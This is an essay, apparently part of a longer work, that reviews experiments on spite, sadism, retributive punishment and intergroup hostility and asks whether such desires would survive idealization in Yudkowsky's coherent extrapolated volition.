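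In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (2012), Erik Kimbrough and Philipp Reiss used auctions in which the winner pays a price set by a losing bid. A losing bidder could therefore make the winner pay more, at no cost to himself and without the winner knowing. People had this chance repeatedly, and most behaved consistently. Most either avoided spite altogether or did as much harm as they could. The formula predicts this when harm is free, because anyone with a negative *a* gains from every dollar the other loses. Karakostas and colleagues left auctions out of their analysis because people often bid too much by mistake. That objection is weaker when a bidder already knows he has lost, and mistakes alone would not obviously produce two such distinct groups.

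Abbink and Herrmann's game gives a rough estimate of how many people are spiteful. In the hidden version, 25.8% of players destroyed money, and 56.3% of those expected the other player to do the same to them. The rest, about 11% of all players, did not expect this, so fear of the other player doesn't explain their choice. The same calculation for the open version gives between 1% and 2%. These figures could be too low, because spiteful people may assume that everyone else is spiteful too, and they would then be counted as acting out of fear.

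The hidden figure is close to the 11% that Chowdhury and colleagues observed when there was nothing to fear. Larger samples suggest a lower number. Bauer and colleagues tested over 10,000 people, including nationally representative samples of adults, and found that roughly 4% were destructive when acting as individuals and 13% when a group shared the responsibility.

Perhaps one person in ten will take a little money from a stranger they neither fear nor resent if nobody can trace it, and fewer will do it openly. This probably overestimates terminal spite, since some of these people want to be ahead of the stranger or are just curious. The sums are also small, and someone who would enjoy costing a stranger three euros may be appalled at the idea of ruining him.

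Whether someone harms others for its own sake can also depend on their circumstances. Among the Namibian herders who expected no attack, 22% of those in areas with poor grazing destroyed money, compared with 7% in areas with better grazing. In an experiment by Blackwell and Diamond, 22% of players were destructive, but none were if they had hugged before the game. Kimbrough and Reiss found that people behaved consistently over repeated trials in the same setting, which doesn't rule out their behaving very differently in another.

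### Pleasure in pain

Losing money to an anonymous stranger may be annoying, but the stranger doesn't see the annoyance, so these games are poor tests of sadism.

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus asked participants to choose one of four unpleasant jobs. They could kill live bugs, help someone else kill them, clean dirty toilets or put a hand in ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise, and the bugs had names such as Muffin. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. About a quarter of participants chose to do the killing themselves, and they scored highest on a questionnaire about sadism.

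Choosing to grind up bugs doesn't prove sadism, because someone might do it to avoid cleaning a toilet. The second experiment dealt with this problem better. Participants could blast loud noise at an opponent who never blasted them. When they could do so without effort, people high in several unpleasant traits, including psychopathy and narcissism, used more noise. But when participants had to complete a tedious task first, only the sadistic ones were willing to do it. People who were merely indifferent to others would have had no reason to do the task.

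In *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (2019), David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian report eight studies with 2,255 people. The more sadistic participants were more aggressive, whether or not the victim had provoked them, and felt more pleasure during the aggression. That pleasure depended on believing that the victim had suffered.

Afterwards, however, the more sadistic participants felt worse. If a sadist hurts people because he expects to feel better, he is mistaken, and more knowledge could correct him. But he might do it for the brief pleasure and accept the bad mood, as drinkers accept hangovers. Or he might want the suffering itself and not care how he feels later. Chester and his co-authors could not randomly assign people to be sadistic, so something else about sadistic people may explain the change in mood.

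A follower of Hobbes could still say that the sadist really wants excitement and would happily get it elsewhere. Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues came close to testing this in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (2021). In one experiment, participants had three maggots and a coffee grinder beside them while they watched either a twenty-minute film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Most left the maggots alone, but thirteen people put at least one in the grinder, and twelve of those thirteen were watching the waterfall.

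In further experiments, boredom also made people more willing to destroy other participants' pay. When doing harm was the only diversion available, boredom had this effect even on people with little sadism. When participants had several other things to do, boredom increased cruelty only among those who were already sadistic. Most people, then, seem to resort to this kind of cruelty only when they have nothing better to do. The sadistic minority still preferred to do harm when they had other amusements, so relieving their boredom would probably make them cruel less often without changing what they enjoy.

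## What people want when they punish

The victims in most of those games had done nothing wrong. Many more people will pay to hurt someone who has cheated, and they usually feel entitled to do it. Economists call this costly punishment. Whether it would survive idealization depends on what the punisher wants. A shopkeeper who wants a thief flogged may hope to prevent the next theft, want the thief to understand what he did, or think he deserves the pain. The same punishment usually serves all three aims, so experimenters have had to create unusual situations in which it doesn't.

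### Paying to punish strangers

In the usual experiment, the public goods game, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who gave nothing. A token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the giver. If all four players give all their tokens, each finishes with 32. If one player keeps his tokens while the other three give all of theirs, he finishes with 44 and they finish with 24 each.

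The players then learn what the others gave and can pay to reduce each other's earnings, typically by three tokens for each token spent. One of the three contributors could spend 4 tokens to cut the free rider's earnings from 44 to 32, leaving herself with 20. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished free riders heavily although it brought them no material benefit, and punished more the further someone fell below the group's standard.

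When a group stays together, a punisher might hope that the free rider will give more next time. In 2002 the same two economists published an experiment that removed this motive by regrouping 240 students in Zurich after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Over six rounds, 84% of the students punished someone at least once, and about a third did so more than five times. In roughly three quarters of the punishments, someone who had given more than average punished someone who had given less. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was allowed and declined when it wasn't. The students also said that free riding would make them angry, and the economists concluded that anger drives the punishment.

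This is called "altruistic punishment" because it costs the punisher money and benefits the free rider's later partners. The name describes the effect of the punishment but not the motive. An angry student may want to protect the later partners, or she may just want the free rider to lose money, without thinking about the partners at all.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Some players also punish the generous. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds. They counted punishment as antisocial when the target had given as much as the punisher or more, so not every target was generous. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common enough in Muscat and Athens to ruin cooperation. On average, players gave 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens. In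 five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish did not significantly increase contributions.

Herrmann and his co-authors think revenge is the likely explanation in most places. Across the whole sample, players punished cooperators more after receiving more punishment in the previous round. They didn't know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess it was one of the generous players. This link was clear in seven cities and weak or absent in the others, so revenge probably isn't the only motive. A player may want to finish ahead of the others, or resent a do-gooder for making him look bad. Players also punished cooperators more harshly in countries where the rule of law is weak and people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. This is only a correlation, like the comparison of Indian castes, but it suggests that how often people punish cooperators depends a good deal on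 where they grew up.

If antisocial punishment is revenge, the free rider and the woman who fined him each believe they are responding to a wrong. More knowledge would help if one of them had the facts wrong, but in this game they may agree on where every token went and still disagree about whether she had the right to fine him.

In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (2005), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tried to separate retaliation from spite by varying how much each token spent on punishment took from its target. Three players each chose to cooperate or defect. If two cooperated and one defected, the cooperators would earn 24 tokens each and the defector 44. In one version, a token spent on punishment removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. In the other, it removed only one token, so punishing someone could not change the gap between the punisher's earnings and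 the target's.

| Who punished whom | Punishment cheap | One token per token |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punishing defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators punishing cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punishing cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |
| Defectors punishing defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |

The defectors almost stopped punishing when they could no longer gain on anyone by doing so. Falk and his co-authors conclude that these players had wanted a bigger lead. The cooperators kept punishing. Those who punished took about eight tokens from each defector in both versions, although they had to spend two and a half times as much to do it in the second. Since punishing at that price could not reduce inequality, the researchers attribute the cooperators' punishment to a desire to harm people who have acted unfairly.

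The conclusion about the cooperators is more secure than the one about the defectors. In the formula from the previous section, someone who pays one token to destroy one token must have an *a* below −1, meaning he values the other's loss more than his own money. A defector with an *a* of −0.5 would punish when it is cheap and stop when it is expensive, even if he did not care about being ahead. So the defectors may simply have been mildly spiteful. But more than half of the cooperators seem to have had an *a* below −1 toward defectors. They had no such feelings toward other cooperators, so their hostility depended entirely on what the target had done.

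### Punishment that teaches nothing

The cooperators might still have been teaching the defectors a lesson to benefit people the defectors would meet later. An experimenter can test for this motive by varying how much good the lesson would do, or by making sure that nobody learns it.

Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson took the first approach in *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), in three studies with about 1,000 participants. They described crimes and asked how severely to punish them. Some details were relevant to what the offender deserved, such as how serious the offence was, and others to deterrence, such as how often offenders get caught. Someone who wants to deter crime should recommend harsher sentences when detection is unlikely, because a thief who expects to get away with it needs a bigger threat to put him off. The sentences participants recommended followed the seriousness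 of the crime and hardly responded to the chance of detection. Yet when asked about punishment in general, participants expressed strong support for deterrence. Perhaps they had never worked out why detection matters, in which case an explanation might change their sentences. The crimes were also imaginary, so participants had nothing at stake and their sentences affected no one.

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, used real money and made some of the punishment secret. The punishers were 111 young men in Zurich. Each punisher and a bystander could entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee then returned half, a quarter or none of it. The punisher could spend up to 5 more francs to reduce the trustee's earnings, and each franc spent reduced them by two. If the punishment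 was open, the trustee received a letter about it. If it was hidden, he received no letter and couldn't tell from his payment whether anyone had punished him. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing they understood this.

Participants punished unfair trustees more than fair ones even in secret. The difference in how likely they were to punish the two groups had an effect size (*d*, measured in standard deviations) of 1.08 when punishment was open and 0.61 when it was hidden. When the bystander was the victim, the figures were 0.89 and 0.56. Much of the urge to punish therefore remained when the offender would never know, but openness clearly added to it.

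Dislike of inequality or general spite could explain some of the hidden punishment, so in other rounds a computer set how much the trustee returned. The punishers faced the same amounts of money but had nobody to blame. They secretly punished the trustee less when the computer had kept their money than when the trustee had (*d* = 0.62). So they wanted, at least partly, for a person to lose money because he was guilty.

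These results don't prove that the men consciously wanted this. In everyday life, people who get punished usually find out, so someone could acquire a habit of punishing and keep to it even in a Zurich experiment where the offender won't find out. The men's own accounts don't help much. On a five-point scale, they rated retribution 1.75 on average as a reason for their choices, and deterrence 3.06. Those who claimed to care about deterrence did spend more on punishment when the offender would hear about it. But the men's ratings of retribution were unrelated to how much they punished in secret.

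Some participants may have been embarrassed to admit that they wanted revenge, and others may not have known that they did. The second group resembles Fred, who says he wants to protect people but actually hates Steve. If an AI showed someone in that group a record of his secret punishments, he might be ashamed and disown the desire, or he might shrug and say that the trustee deserved it. Crockett and her co-authors didn't ask participants how they would react to such a record.

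Thomas Nadelhoffer and co-authors had made a similar point in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* (2013). In earlier research the offender could normally expect to learn of his punishment, so people who seemed to want retribution might have wanted to tell him something. Nadelhoffer and his colleagues ran two studies in which the offender would never find out. In one, participants judged whether it was right to punish him, and in the other they could pay to take money from a player who had treated them badly. People favoured punishment in both.

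### Wanting the offender to understand

People might find open punishment more appealing because the offender suffers more when he knows about it, or because they want him to know why he is being punished.

The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer and his colleagues compared these explanations by measuring how satisfied people felt afterwards. According to the British Psychological Society's account of the first study, participants whose partner lost money by chance were as satisfied as those who had taken revenge. Among participants who took revenge, those whose partner wrote back and seemed to recognize he had done wrong tended to be more satisfied than those who heard nothing. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?*, a survey of this research, concludes that the offender's understanding mattered much more than his suffering. However, the equal satisfaction from revenge and bad luck could mean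 either that the loss itself was satisfying, whatever caused it, or that revenge without a reply gave people very little satisfaction.

In *Get the Message* (2014), Friederike Funk, Victoria McGeer and Gollwitzer varied what the offender said after the punishment. Victims were most satisfied when he recognized why they had punished him and showed that his attitude toward what he had done had changed. "It is not the act itself that makes punishment satisfying," Funk says in PsyPost's *Victims want to change not just punish offenders* (2014). Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues later compared a message expressing respect for the victim with one admitting the wrong and promising not to repeat it. Both made victims more satisfied and more willing to reconcile, but the second had a larger effect.

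What satisfies people after revenge may differ from what they wanted beforehand, and other experiments suggest that people are bad at predicting how revenge will make them feel. A better test is whether people will give up some of the harm in exchange for being understood. In *It’s Not about the Money. It’s about Sending a Message!*, Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020) tested this by pairing people online to share the tedious task of adjusting 50 sliders for equal pay. One partner assigned 40 or 45 of the sliders to the other. The overworked partner then learned that both would get a surprise bonus of a dollar, and that he could take nothing, 50 cents or 90 cents from the other person's bonus at no cost to himself.

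Only the 50-cent punishment could come with a message. In the group with no message, 20% of the 199 participants took 50 cents and 43% took 90 cents. In another group, where the message told the offender that he had lost 50 cents because he had been unfair, 41% took 50 cents and only about 25% took 90 cents. A message that mentioned the loss without the reason had no significant effect. Participants expected the offender to feel equally bad with or without the reason, so a wish to hurt him more doesn't explain why they chose to give it. Some chose to give it in the hope that he would treat others better, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the effect of including the reason.

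Many people were therefore willing to punish less harshly to be understood. But the explanation reduced the harm only slightly overall. The offender lost about 48 cents on average with no message and about 43 with the explanation. The share of people who took nothing was 37% without a message and about 34% with the explanation. The experiment also didn't let people explain the grievance and leave the bonus alone, which is the choice that would matter most here. And no one could find out whether the offender had understood the explanation.

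Molnar and his co-authors report very little evidence of purely retributive motives, while Crockett and her co-authors report clear evidence of them. They disagree partly because they define retribution differently. Molnar's group counts a motive as retributive only if the punisher wants the offender to feel bad, so it classes the 63% who secretly took money from someone who would never notice as people who care about fair shares. Crockett's group would call much the same behaviour retribution. Neither experiment quite measures the desire for deserved suffering, because a trustee who doesn't know he has lost two francs isn't suffering. The secret punishers wanted him to have less because of what he did, which is closer to a conditional form of spite.

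Knowledge would also have changed these punishers' minds. They didn't know that the person who handed out the sliders had only two options, 40 or 45, and could not have chosen a fair split.

### When acknowledgement could replace the harm

Suppose the man whose barn burned down wants to beat his neighbour until the neighbour grasps what he did. If the neighbour came to the door the next morning, described what it must have been like to watch the barn burn, and offered to rebuild it, the beating would serve no purpose. The desire to hurt him would be instrumental, and idealization should dissolve it by offering a much better way to get what the man wants. If people grow up farther together, as Yudkowsky imagines, offenders will understand their victims without being beaten.

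However, apologies are easy to fake. The man might believe his neighbour only if the neighbour accepted some loss, just as courts take a guilty plea more seriously when the defendant gives something up by making it. The harm would then serve as proof of sincerity. The man would also lose this reason for wanting it if he could see directly that his neighbour was sorry, as the AI in Yudkowsky's story can see into Fred's mind.

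If the man wants his neighbour to suffer because he thinks his neighbour deserves it, the visit doesn't remove his reason, and no substitute for the suffering could satisfy him. The apology may even irritate him, because it makes it harder to do what he still thinks is right. We can't tell from these experiments how many people would still want to punish an offender they knew was harmless and sincerely sorry, since most of the experiments gave people either a punishment without remorse or remorse that came after the punishment.

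### Moore's defence of desert

Some philosophers who have thought about punishment for decades believe they would still want it in such a case, and would be right to. The best known is Michael Moore, whose *The Moral Worth of Retribution* (1987) and *Placing Blame* (1997) defend retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that this is reason enough to punish them.

Moore argues from considered judgements, the verdicts people reach about particular cases when they are calm and well informed. He describes a man who committed a brutal rape and robbery, then removes every practical reason for punishing him. The man has since lost all sexual desire in an accident and inherited a fortune, so he won't rape again and has no need to rob. The state could frighten other criminals just as much by faking his punishment. Moore expects most people to feel that the man should still be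 punished. If so, the principle that best explains their judgement is that he deserves it, since deterrence can't be what they care about here.

Moore takes seriously Nietzsche's suggestion that the urge to punish draws on resentment, fear and cruelty. In response, he asks readers to imagine that they committed the crime themselves. One of his examples is Richard Herrin, a Yale graduate who killed his sleeping girlfriend, Bonnie Garland, with a hammer. Moore thinks that if he had done this, he would feel so guilty that he would want to die, and would judge that he deserved to suffer. This judgement comes from guilt, which a decent person would feel, and can't come from resentment of someone else. Moore says that if we would deserve to suffer for such a crime, we shouldn't deny that Herrin does, because that would treat him as less of a responsible person than ourselves.

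The step from guilt to deserved suffering is open to doubt. Someone who has killed his girlfriend might feel that he must confess, or devote his life to her family, without thinking that his own pain would put anything right. Moore's argument also assumes that Herrin was responsible for what he did, so a reader who stopped believing in free will might reject it. But the argument does show that a person can keep his retributive feelings after examining them for a long time, even when he knows the usual criticisms.

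### Greene's reply

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argues that Moore and others like him are misreading their own emotions. Punishment has useful effects, chiefly deterrence, and creatures who punished cheats did better than those who didn't. Our ancestors evolved to be angry at cheats and eager to see them suffer, which was simpler than evolving a theory of deterrence. People who have these feelings then look for a justification, and philosophers among them arrive at the idea of desert.

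Greene compares them to a woman who goes on many dates and explains in detail why she liked some of the men and not others. One was witty, and another had a huge ego. Her friend notices that she liked all the very tall men and none of the rest. Her explanations might be right, but it would be a strange coincidence if wit and modesty always went with height. Greene argues that it would be a similar coincidence if the moral truth about punishment matched feelings that evolved because they were useful.

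Some later evidence fits his account. Krasnow (2016) found that when people don't know how someone would treat them personally, they infer it from how he treats others and punish him accordingly. When they do know, they base their punishment on that knowledge. If our sense of what people deserve depended only on their wrongdoing, it shouldn't matter so much whether the wrongdoer would treat us well.

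Explaining where a feeling came from doesn't automatically discredit it. Our concern for children probably evolved because it helped our genes spread, but few parents who learn this conclude that their children don't matter. Greene thinks we should promote everyone's welfare, and that view presumably owes something to evolved sympathy too, so he needs a reason to trust sympathy more than anger. One possible reason is that people still want to punish when punishment can't have its useful effects, such as when it is secret. But people also grieve for the dead, whom grief can't help, and we don't usually call that a mistake.

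Drawing on a similar account of evolution, the psychologist Michael McCullough argues in *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015) that revenge evolved as a deterrent, and that institutions that take this into account could offer people other ways to satisfy the urge. This may work for some avengers, but not for those who want revenge for its own sake, whatever it evolved for.

### What each view predicts

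If Moore is right, idealization would make retributive desires more accurate without removing them. People would stop wanting to punish the innocent, the insane and those who had no fair option, and they would lose the part of their anger that was really envy or fear. They would still want guilty people to suffer in proportion to what they did. That desire might well become firmer, because nothing would be left to make them uneasy about it.

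Greene's view predicts the opposite for someone who wants a murderer to suffer only because she believes that justice requires it. Once she understood where her sense of justice came from, she would no longer trust it on this point, and she would support punishment only where it did some good. Her desire would weaken and perhaps dissolve, though she might still feel a pull toward revenge, much as people still see an optical illusion after measuring the lines.

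But some people may want the murderer to suffer without basing that desire on any claim about justice. Shaun Nichols, one of Nadelhoffer's co-authors, has argued that ordinary retributivism is "brute", meaning that people don't derive it from their other beliefs. If he is right, Greene's explanation gives them nothing to correct. The woman whose brother was murdered could accept it and answer that she wants the man to suffer and never thought she had discovered a truth about the universe.

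Retributive desires matter more for CEV than most hostile desires do, because they wouldn't cancel out as mutual hatreds would. People in hostile nations who agree on little else may agree that someone who tortures children should suffer for it. If that desire survived reflection in most of them, it would come out of the process as one that humanity shares.

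## Hostility toward other groups

The men who secretly fined a trustee in Zurich were angry with one person over one thing he had done. People who hate a group often want to harm members they have never met, and can keep wanting to no matter what any single member does.

Some of what looks like hatred of other groups may only be loyalty to one's own. In 1906 the sociologist William Graham Sumner claimed that loyalty to one's own group and hatred of outsiders grow together. The psychologist Gordon Allport disagreed in 1954. He thought that people become attached to their own group first, and may then like, ignore or hate the others.

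After reviewing later evidence, Brewer (1999) sided with Allport in *The Psychology of Prejudice*. She and a colleague had studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all of which thought themselves more honest, friendly and trustworthy than their neighbours. But how highly a group thought of itself was almost uncorrelated with how much distance it kept from the others. One person told the researchers, "we have our ways and they have their ways". In laboratory experiments, people also favour their own group when handing out money, but mostly stop doing so when handing out something unpleasant.

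Brewer explains group loyalty without assuming that groups need enemies. People can't survive alone, so they have to help and trust each other, but someone who helps everybody will be exploited. A group limits this risk because its members know whom they should help and who should help them. Outsiders are just people they owe less. People could therefore keep this kind of loyalty after idealization without being hostile to anyone.

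However, people can keep their distance from their neighbours without wishing them harm, and we can't infer from a comparison of 30 groups whether the most loyal individuals are also the most hostile. Brewer herself thinks that many of the more virulent forms of racism probably come from hostility to outsiders rather than favouritism toward one's own group.

### Helping one's group without harming the other

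A soldier who shells an enemy town helps his own side and harms the other, so we can't tell from the shelling which of these he wanted. The same problem affects an economic game called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, in which players can help their own group only by harming another. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, solved it by adding a harmless way to help. In a later version, two groups of three play against each other, and each player makes one of these choices:

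| Choice | Player receives | Each of two teammates | Each of three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | €40 | nothing | nothing |
| Help own group and harm the other | €20 | gains €20 | loses €20 |
| Help own group only | €20 | gains €20 | nothing |

If all six players keep their money, each finishes with €40. If they all help without harming, each finishes with €60. If they all choose harm, the gains and losses cancel out and everyone finishes with nothing.

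Both ways of helping cost the player €20 and benefit his teammates equally. The only difference is that one also makes the opponents lose €60. Under the formula for spite, a player who is willing to help his team should choose the harmful option if his *a* toward the opponents is even slightly below zero.

When players could help their group only by harming the other group, they contributed about 30% of their money. When they could also help their group without harming the other, they put only about 6% into the harmful option. In a later experiment, the groups first played several rounds without the harmless option, which gave them a history of conflict, and the results were similar.

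But these players were strangers whom the experimenters had just put into groups, so they had little reason to hate each other.

### Rival fans and political enemies

*“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) ran the game with 395 fans of four German football clubs. Some played against fans of a bitter rival (Dortmund against Schalke, for example). Others played against fans of a club with no special rivalry, or against another group of fans of their own club. Given the three choices in the table, 56% helped their own group without harming the other, and 23% chose to harm the other group.

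The fans harmed their bitterest rivals no more readily than they harmed fans of their own club, so hatred of rival clubs doesn't explain why this figure is so much higher than before. Perhaps they wanted to beat whoever they were playing, or misunderstood the options. Choosing harm was also unlikely to have any consequences, since only six participants would be paid according to their decisions.

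The rivalry did matter when Weisel and Böhm replaced the option to harm opponents with an option to help them. A player could now give €20 to each teammate, or €20 to each teammate and each opponent, at the same cost to himself. Of the fans who faced a bitter rival, 60% chose the option that gave the rivals nothing. Many fans therefore wanted their rivals to have less, but most would not take money away from them.

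Weisel and Böhm found a similar pattern among 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties. The students were not significantly more likely to harm supporters of an opposing mainstream party than supporters of their own, but they were more likely to refuse to help them. They treated supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), whose moral convictions they considered opposed to their own, much worse. About half of those who gave up money for their own group also chose to harm the NPD supporters. When the choice was instead whether to help the NPD supporters, 85% of those who contributed gave them nothing.

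Some of these students may have wanted NPD supporters to lose money for its own sake. Others may have wanted this only because they feared the money would help a party they considered dangerous. The game doesn't distinguish between these motives.

The difference between harming and refusing to help also matters for idealization, because people may find it hard to defend on reflection. A Dortmund fan can leave a Schalke fan €20 worse off either by taking €20 from him or by refusing to give him €20 when giving would cost the Dortmund fan nothing. If the Dortmund fan comes to see these as morally equivalent, he may start giving because both seem wrong, or start taking because both seem acceptable. Weisel and Böhm suggest that teaching people about the similarity could reduce discrimination, but it might also lead some people to drop their objection to doing harm.

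### When other people start it

A person may also form a hostile wish only when others act on theirs. *Social contagion of ethnic hostility* (Bauer, Cahlíková et al., 2018) tested this with adolescents in eastern Slovakia, which has a history of animosity toward the Roma minority. Participants could give up some of their own resources to harm someone else, after seeing what peers had done in the same situation.

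Participants treated Roma no worse than members of their own ethnic group when their peers had been peaceful. If their peers had been destructive, participants tended to copy them, and this tendency was more than twice as strong when the victim was Roma. Loyalty to their own group could explain part of this difference, because it may have made participants reluctant to copy attacks on that group. But it can't explain why they paid to hurt Roma strangers, since their own group gained nothing.

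Bauer and colleagues also asked people how socially appropriate this behaviour was. People did not generally consider it more acceptable to harm Roma, but their answers about Roma depended more on the social context. So a destructive peer may change what people think they can get away with more than how they feel. This would fit the earlier finding that people destroy more of a stranger's money when nobody can trace the destruction to them.

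In *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities* (2023), Bauer, Cahlíková and three co-authors studied scapegoating, in which people punish someone for what another person did. They gave Slovaks from the ethnic majority the chance to punish an innocent bystander. Participants punished Roma bystanders more than twice as much as other bystanders when someone had harmed a member of the participants' own group, but treated both alike when nobody had.

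Correcting a false belief wouldn't obviously prevent this punishment, since the punishers had no evidence that the bystander had done anything wrong. They might still be ashamed of it if they thought about it calmly, because it conflicts with the ordinary view that only guilty people deserve punishment. The result also depends on the people around them. If the Slovaks in Yudkowsky's extrapolation grew up farther together among peaceful people, this hostility might never appear, while among destructive people it could spread quickly. Neither experiment shows which of these surroundings would bring out what they really want.

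### Whether the cruel fail to see their victims as human

A popular explanation of atrocities is that people can be cruel to another group because they don't see its members as human, which psychologists call dehumanization. Herbert Kelman, Albert Bandura and others developed this idea in the 1970s. In their theory, people normally feel inhibited about harming other human beings, and propaganda that describes a minority as rats or cockroaches weakens the inhibition. If this explains group cruelty, the cruelty rests on a mistake, because the victims can think, suffer and love their children. Idealization would make this clear to the people who harm them.

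The philosopher Kate Manne criticized this view in *Humanism: A Critique* (2016), and the psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar case in *The Root of All Cruelty?* (2017). Critics point out that perpetrators often humiliate their victims, put them on show trials, force them to watch each other suffer and tell them they deserve it. None of this would make sense if the perpetrators thought their victims were less than human. Even calling a man a rat is an attempt to degrade him, which works only because he is human and minds being called one.

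Manne discusses Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. Rodger said he was punishing women for ignoring him and throwing themselves at other men. He knew that women could love and choose and was furious that they had not chosen him, so telling him more about their inner lives would not have removed that grievance.

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested the disagreement in five experiments. They distinguished harming someone to get something else from harming him because he supposedly deserves it. They expected that ignoring the victim's mind would make people more willing to harm him for gain, but no more willing to punish him.

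In one experiment, 101 Americans answered questions about drone strikes, some about strikes that kill Iraqi civilians as collateral damage and others about strikes that kill terrorists. The less mental life participants attributed to the civilians, the more they approved of the strikes (a correlation of −0.34). For terrorists, the relationship was not significant.

In another study, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some imagined receiving $2 million for it, while others read that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The stranger was either "a man" or John, a 29-year-old who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to break the thumb for money was 4.64 for the unnamed man and 3.90 for John. When the aim was to punish him, the averages were 4.04 and 4.13, so the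 description made almost no difference.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem. The difference between the money group's and the punishment group's reactions to the description was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). Calling someone "a man" also leaves out details about him without denying that he is human. And people who would break someone's thumb in an imagined scenario might refuse to do it in real life.

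The last experiment produced clearer results. Participants read about a sleeping stranger, and some imagined pricking his finger with a pin. When the stranger was described as evil and as enjoying making others suffer, participants who imagined doing this to punish him rated his capacity for thought and feeling higher than those who didn't (3.60 against 2.98 on a five-point scale). Imagining the same act for 10 dollars had no significant effect. Rai and colleagues suggest that people who punish want to punish someone who can understand what is happening to him. This fits the evidence that victims want offenders to understand why they are being punished.

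Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, defend the older view. They combined earlier research on 128,022 people and found that those who considered a group less than human were more likely to support violence against it (a correlation of 0.35). After they accounted for this, disliking the group was not significantly linked to support for violence. However, most of the research measured dislike only as cold feelings, which might miss real hatred.

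They therefore surveyed 3,773 people, including Russians and Ukrainians during their war, Israelis and Palestinians a month after the attacks of October 2023, and Hindus and Muslims in India. This time they also measured hatred, anger, disgust and the belief that the other group is immoral. People who dehumanized the other group still supported more extreme violence in every sample. The researchers asked most of those who had given a group a low rating what they had meant. Of these, 59% said they believed, in some sense, that its members were truly less than human, and the rest said they had meant it as a metaphor.

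Rai's team asked whether victims can plan, feel pain and love, while Landry's team asked how human they are, using a picture of human evolution from a four-legged ancestor to an upright person. A Ukrainian might say that the Russian soldiers who shelled her town aren't truly human, even though she knows they feel pain and plan their attacks. Landry and colleagues accept that dehumanization can take this form. They mention that devout Nazis knew Jews belonged to the human species but thought they lacked the moral qualities of "true" humans, a belief that can make killing seem righteous.

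Research on punishing criminals raises the same difficulty. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people who dehumanized offenders recommended harsher punishment, even after accounting for their outrage. But in such studies, describing someone as lacking self-restraint, like an animal, can count as dehumanizing him, and it is also a criticism of his character. A more recent study, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, attributes the harsher punishment to the criticism of character, as its title indicates.

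Surveys also can't establish that dehumanization comes before support for violence. Someone who already wants to bomb a city may justify it by deciding that its inhabitants are subhuman. Landry and colleagues tried to settle this with an experiment on 753 Americans, using a treatment that reduces dehumanization. They conclude that dehumanization can increase support for violence, but they measured both at a single point in time, so which changed first remains uncertain.

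People who say that their enemies are less than human may therefore be making a factual mistake or a moral judgement. Evidence can prove a man wrong if he thinks that foreign labourers barely feel pain. But if he thinks that they are too wicked to count as fully human, evidence that they feel pain does not contradict him, and he may be glad that they can suffer.

### Ignorance, threat and condemnation

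Knowledge should most change the behaviour of people who ignore their victims' suffering but do not want it. Rai and colleagues suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have mainly reduced the German public's sympathy, rather than increased officials' hatred. A shopkeeper who looked away while the police took his neighbours might have objected if he had clearly understood what would happen to them and how it would feel, assuming he had some sympathy to begin with. Knowledge should also weaken hostility based on false beliefs about what the other side thinks or intends. Experimenters have tried to correct such beliefs directly.

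Hostility can also come from a threat, and then loyalty to one's own group and hatred of the other tend to go together. Brewer describes a study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing. Those who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, with whom they saw themselves in conflict. Participants' attitudes toward English-speaking whites or whites in general did not depend on how strongly they identified with their group.

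As with the burned barn, learning the facts could end this hostility or confirm it, depending on whether the threat is real. Suppose two villages depend on a well that can't supply both. Each may want the other to leave even if neither hates the other, and a second well would satisfy both. But reflection alone wouldn't end the shortage. Anyone idealizing the villagers' wishes has to decide whether to ask what they would want with one well or with two, and the answers could be very different.

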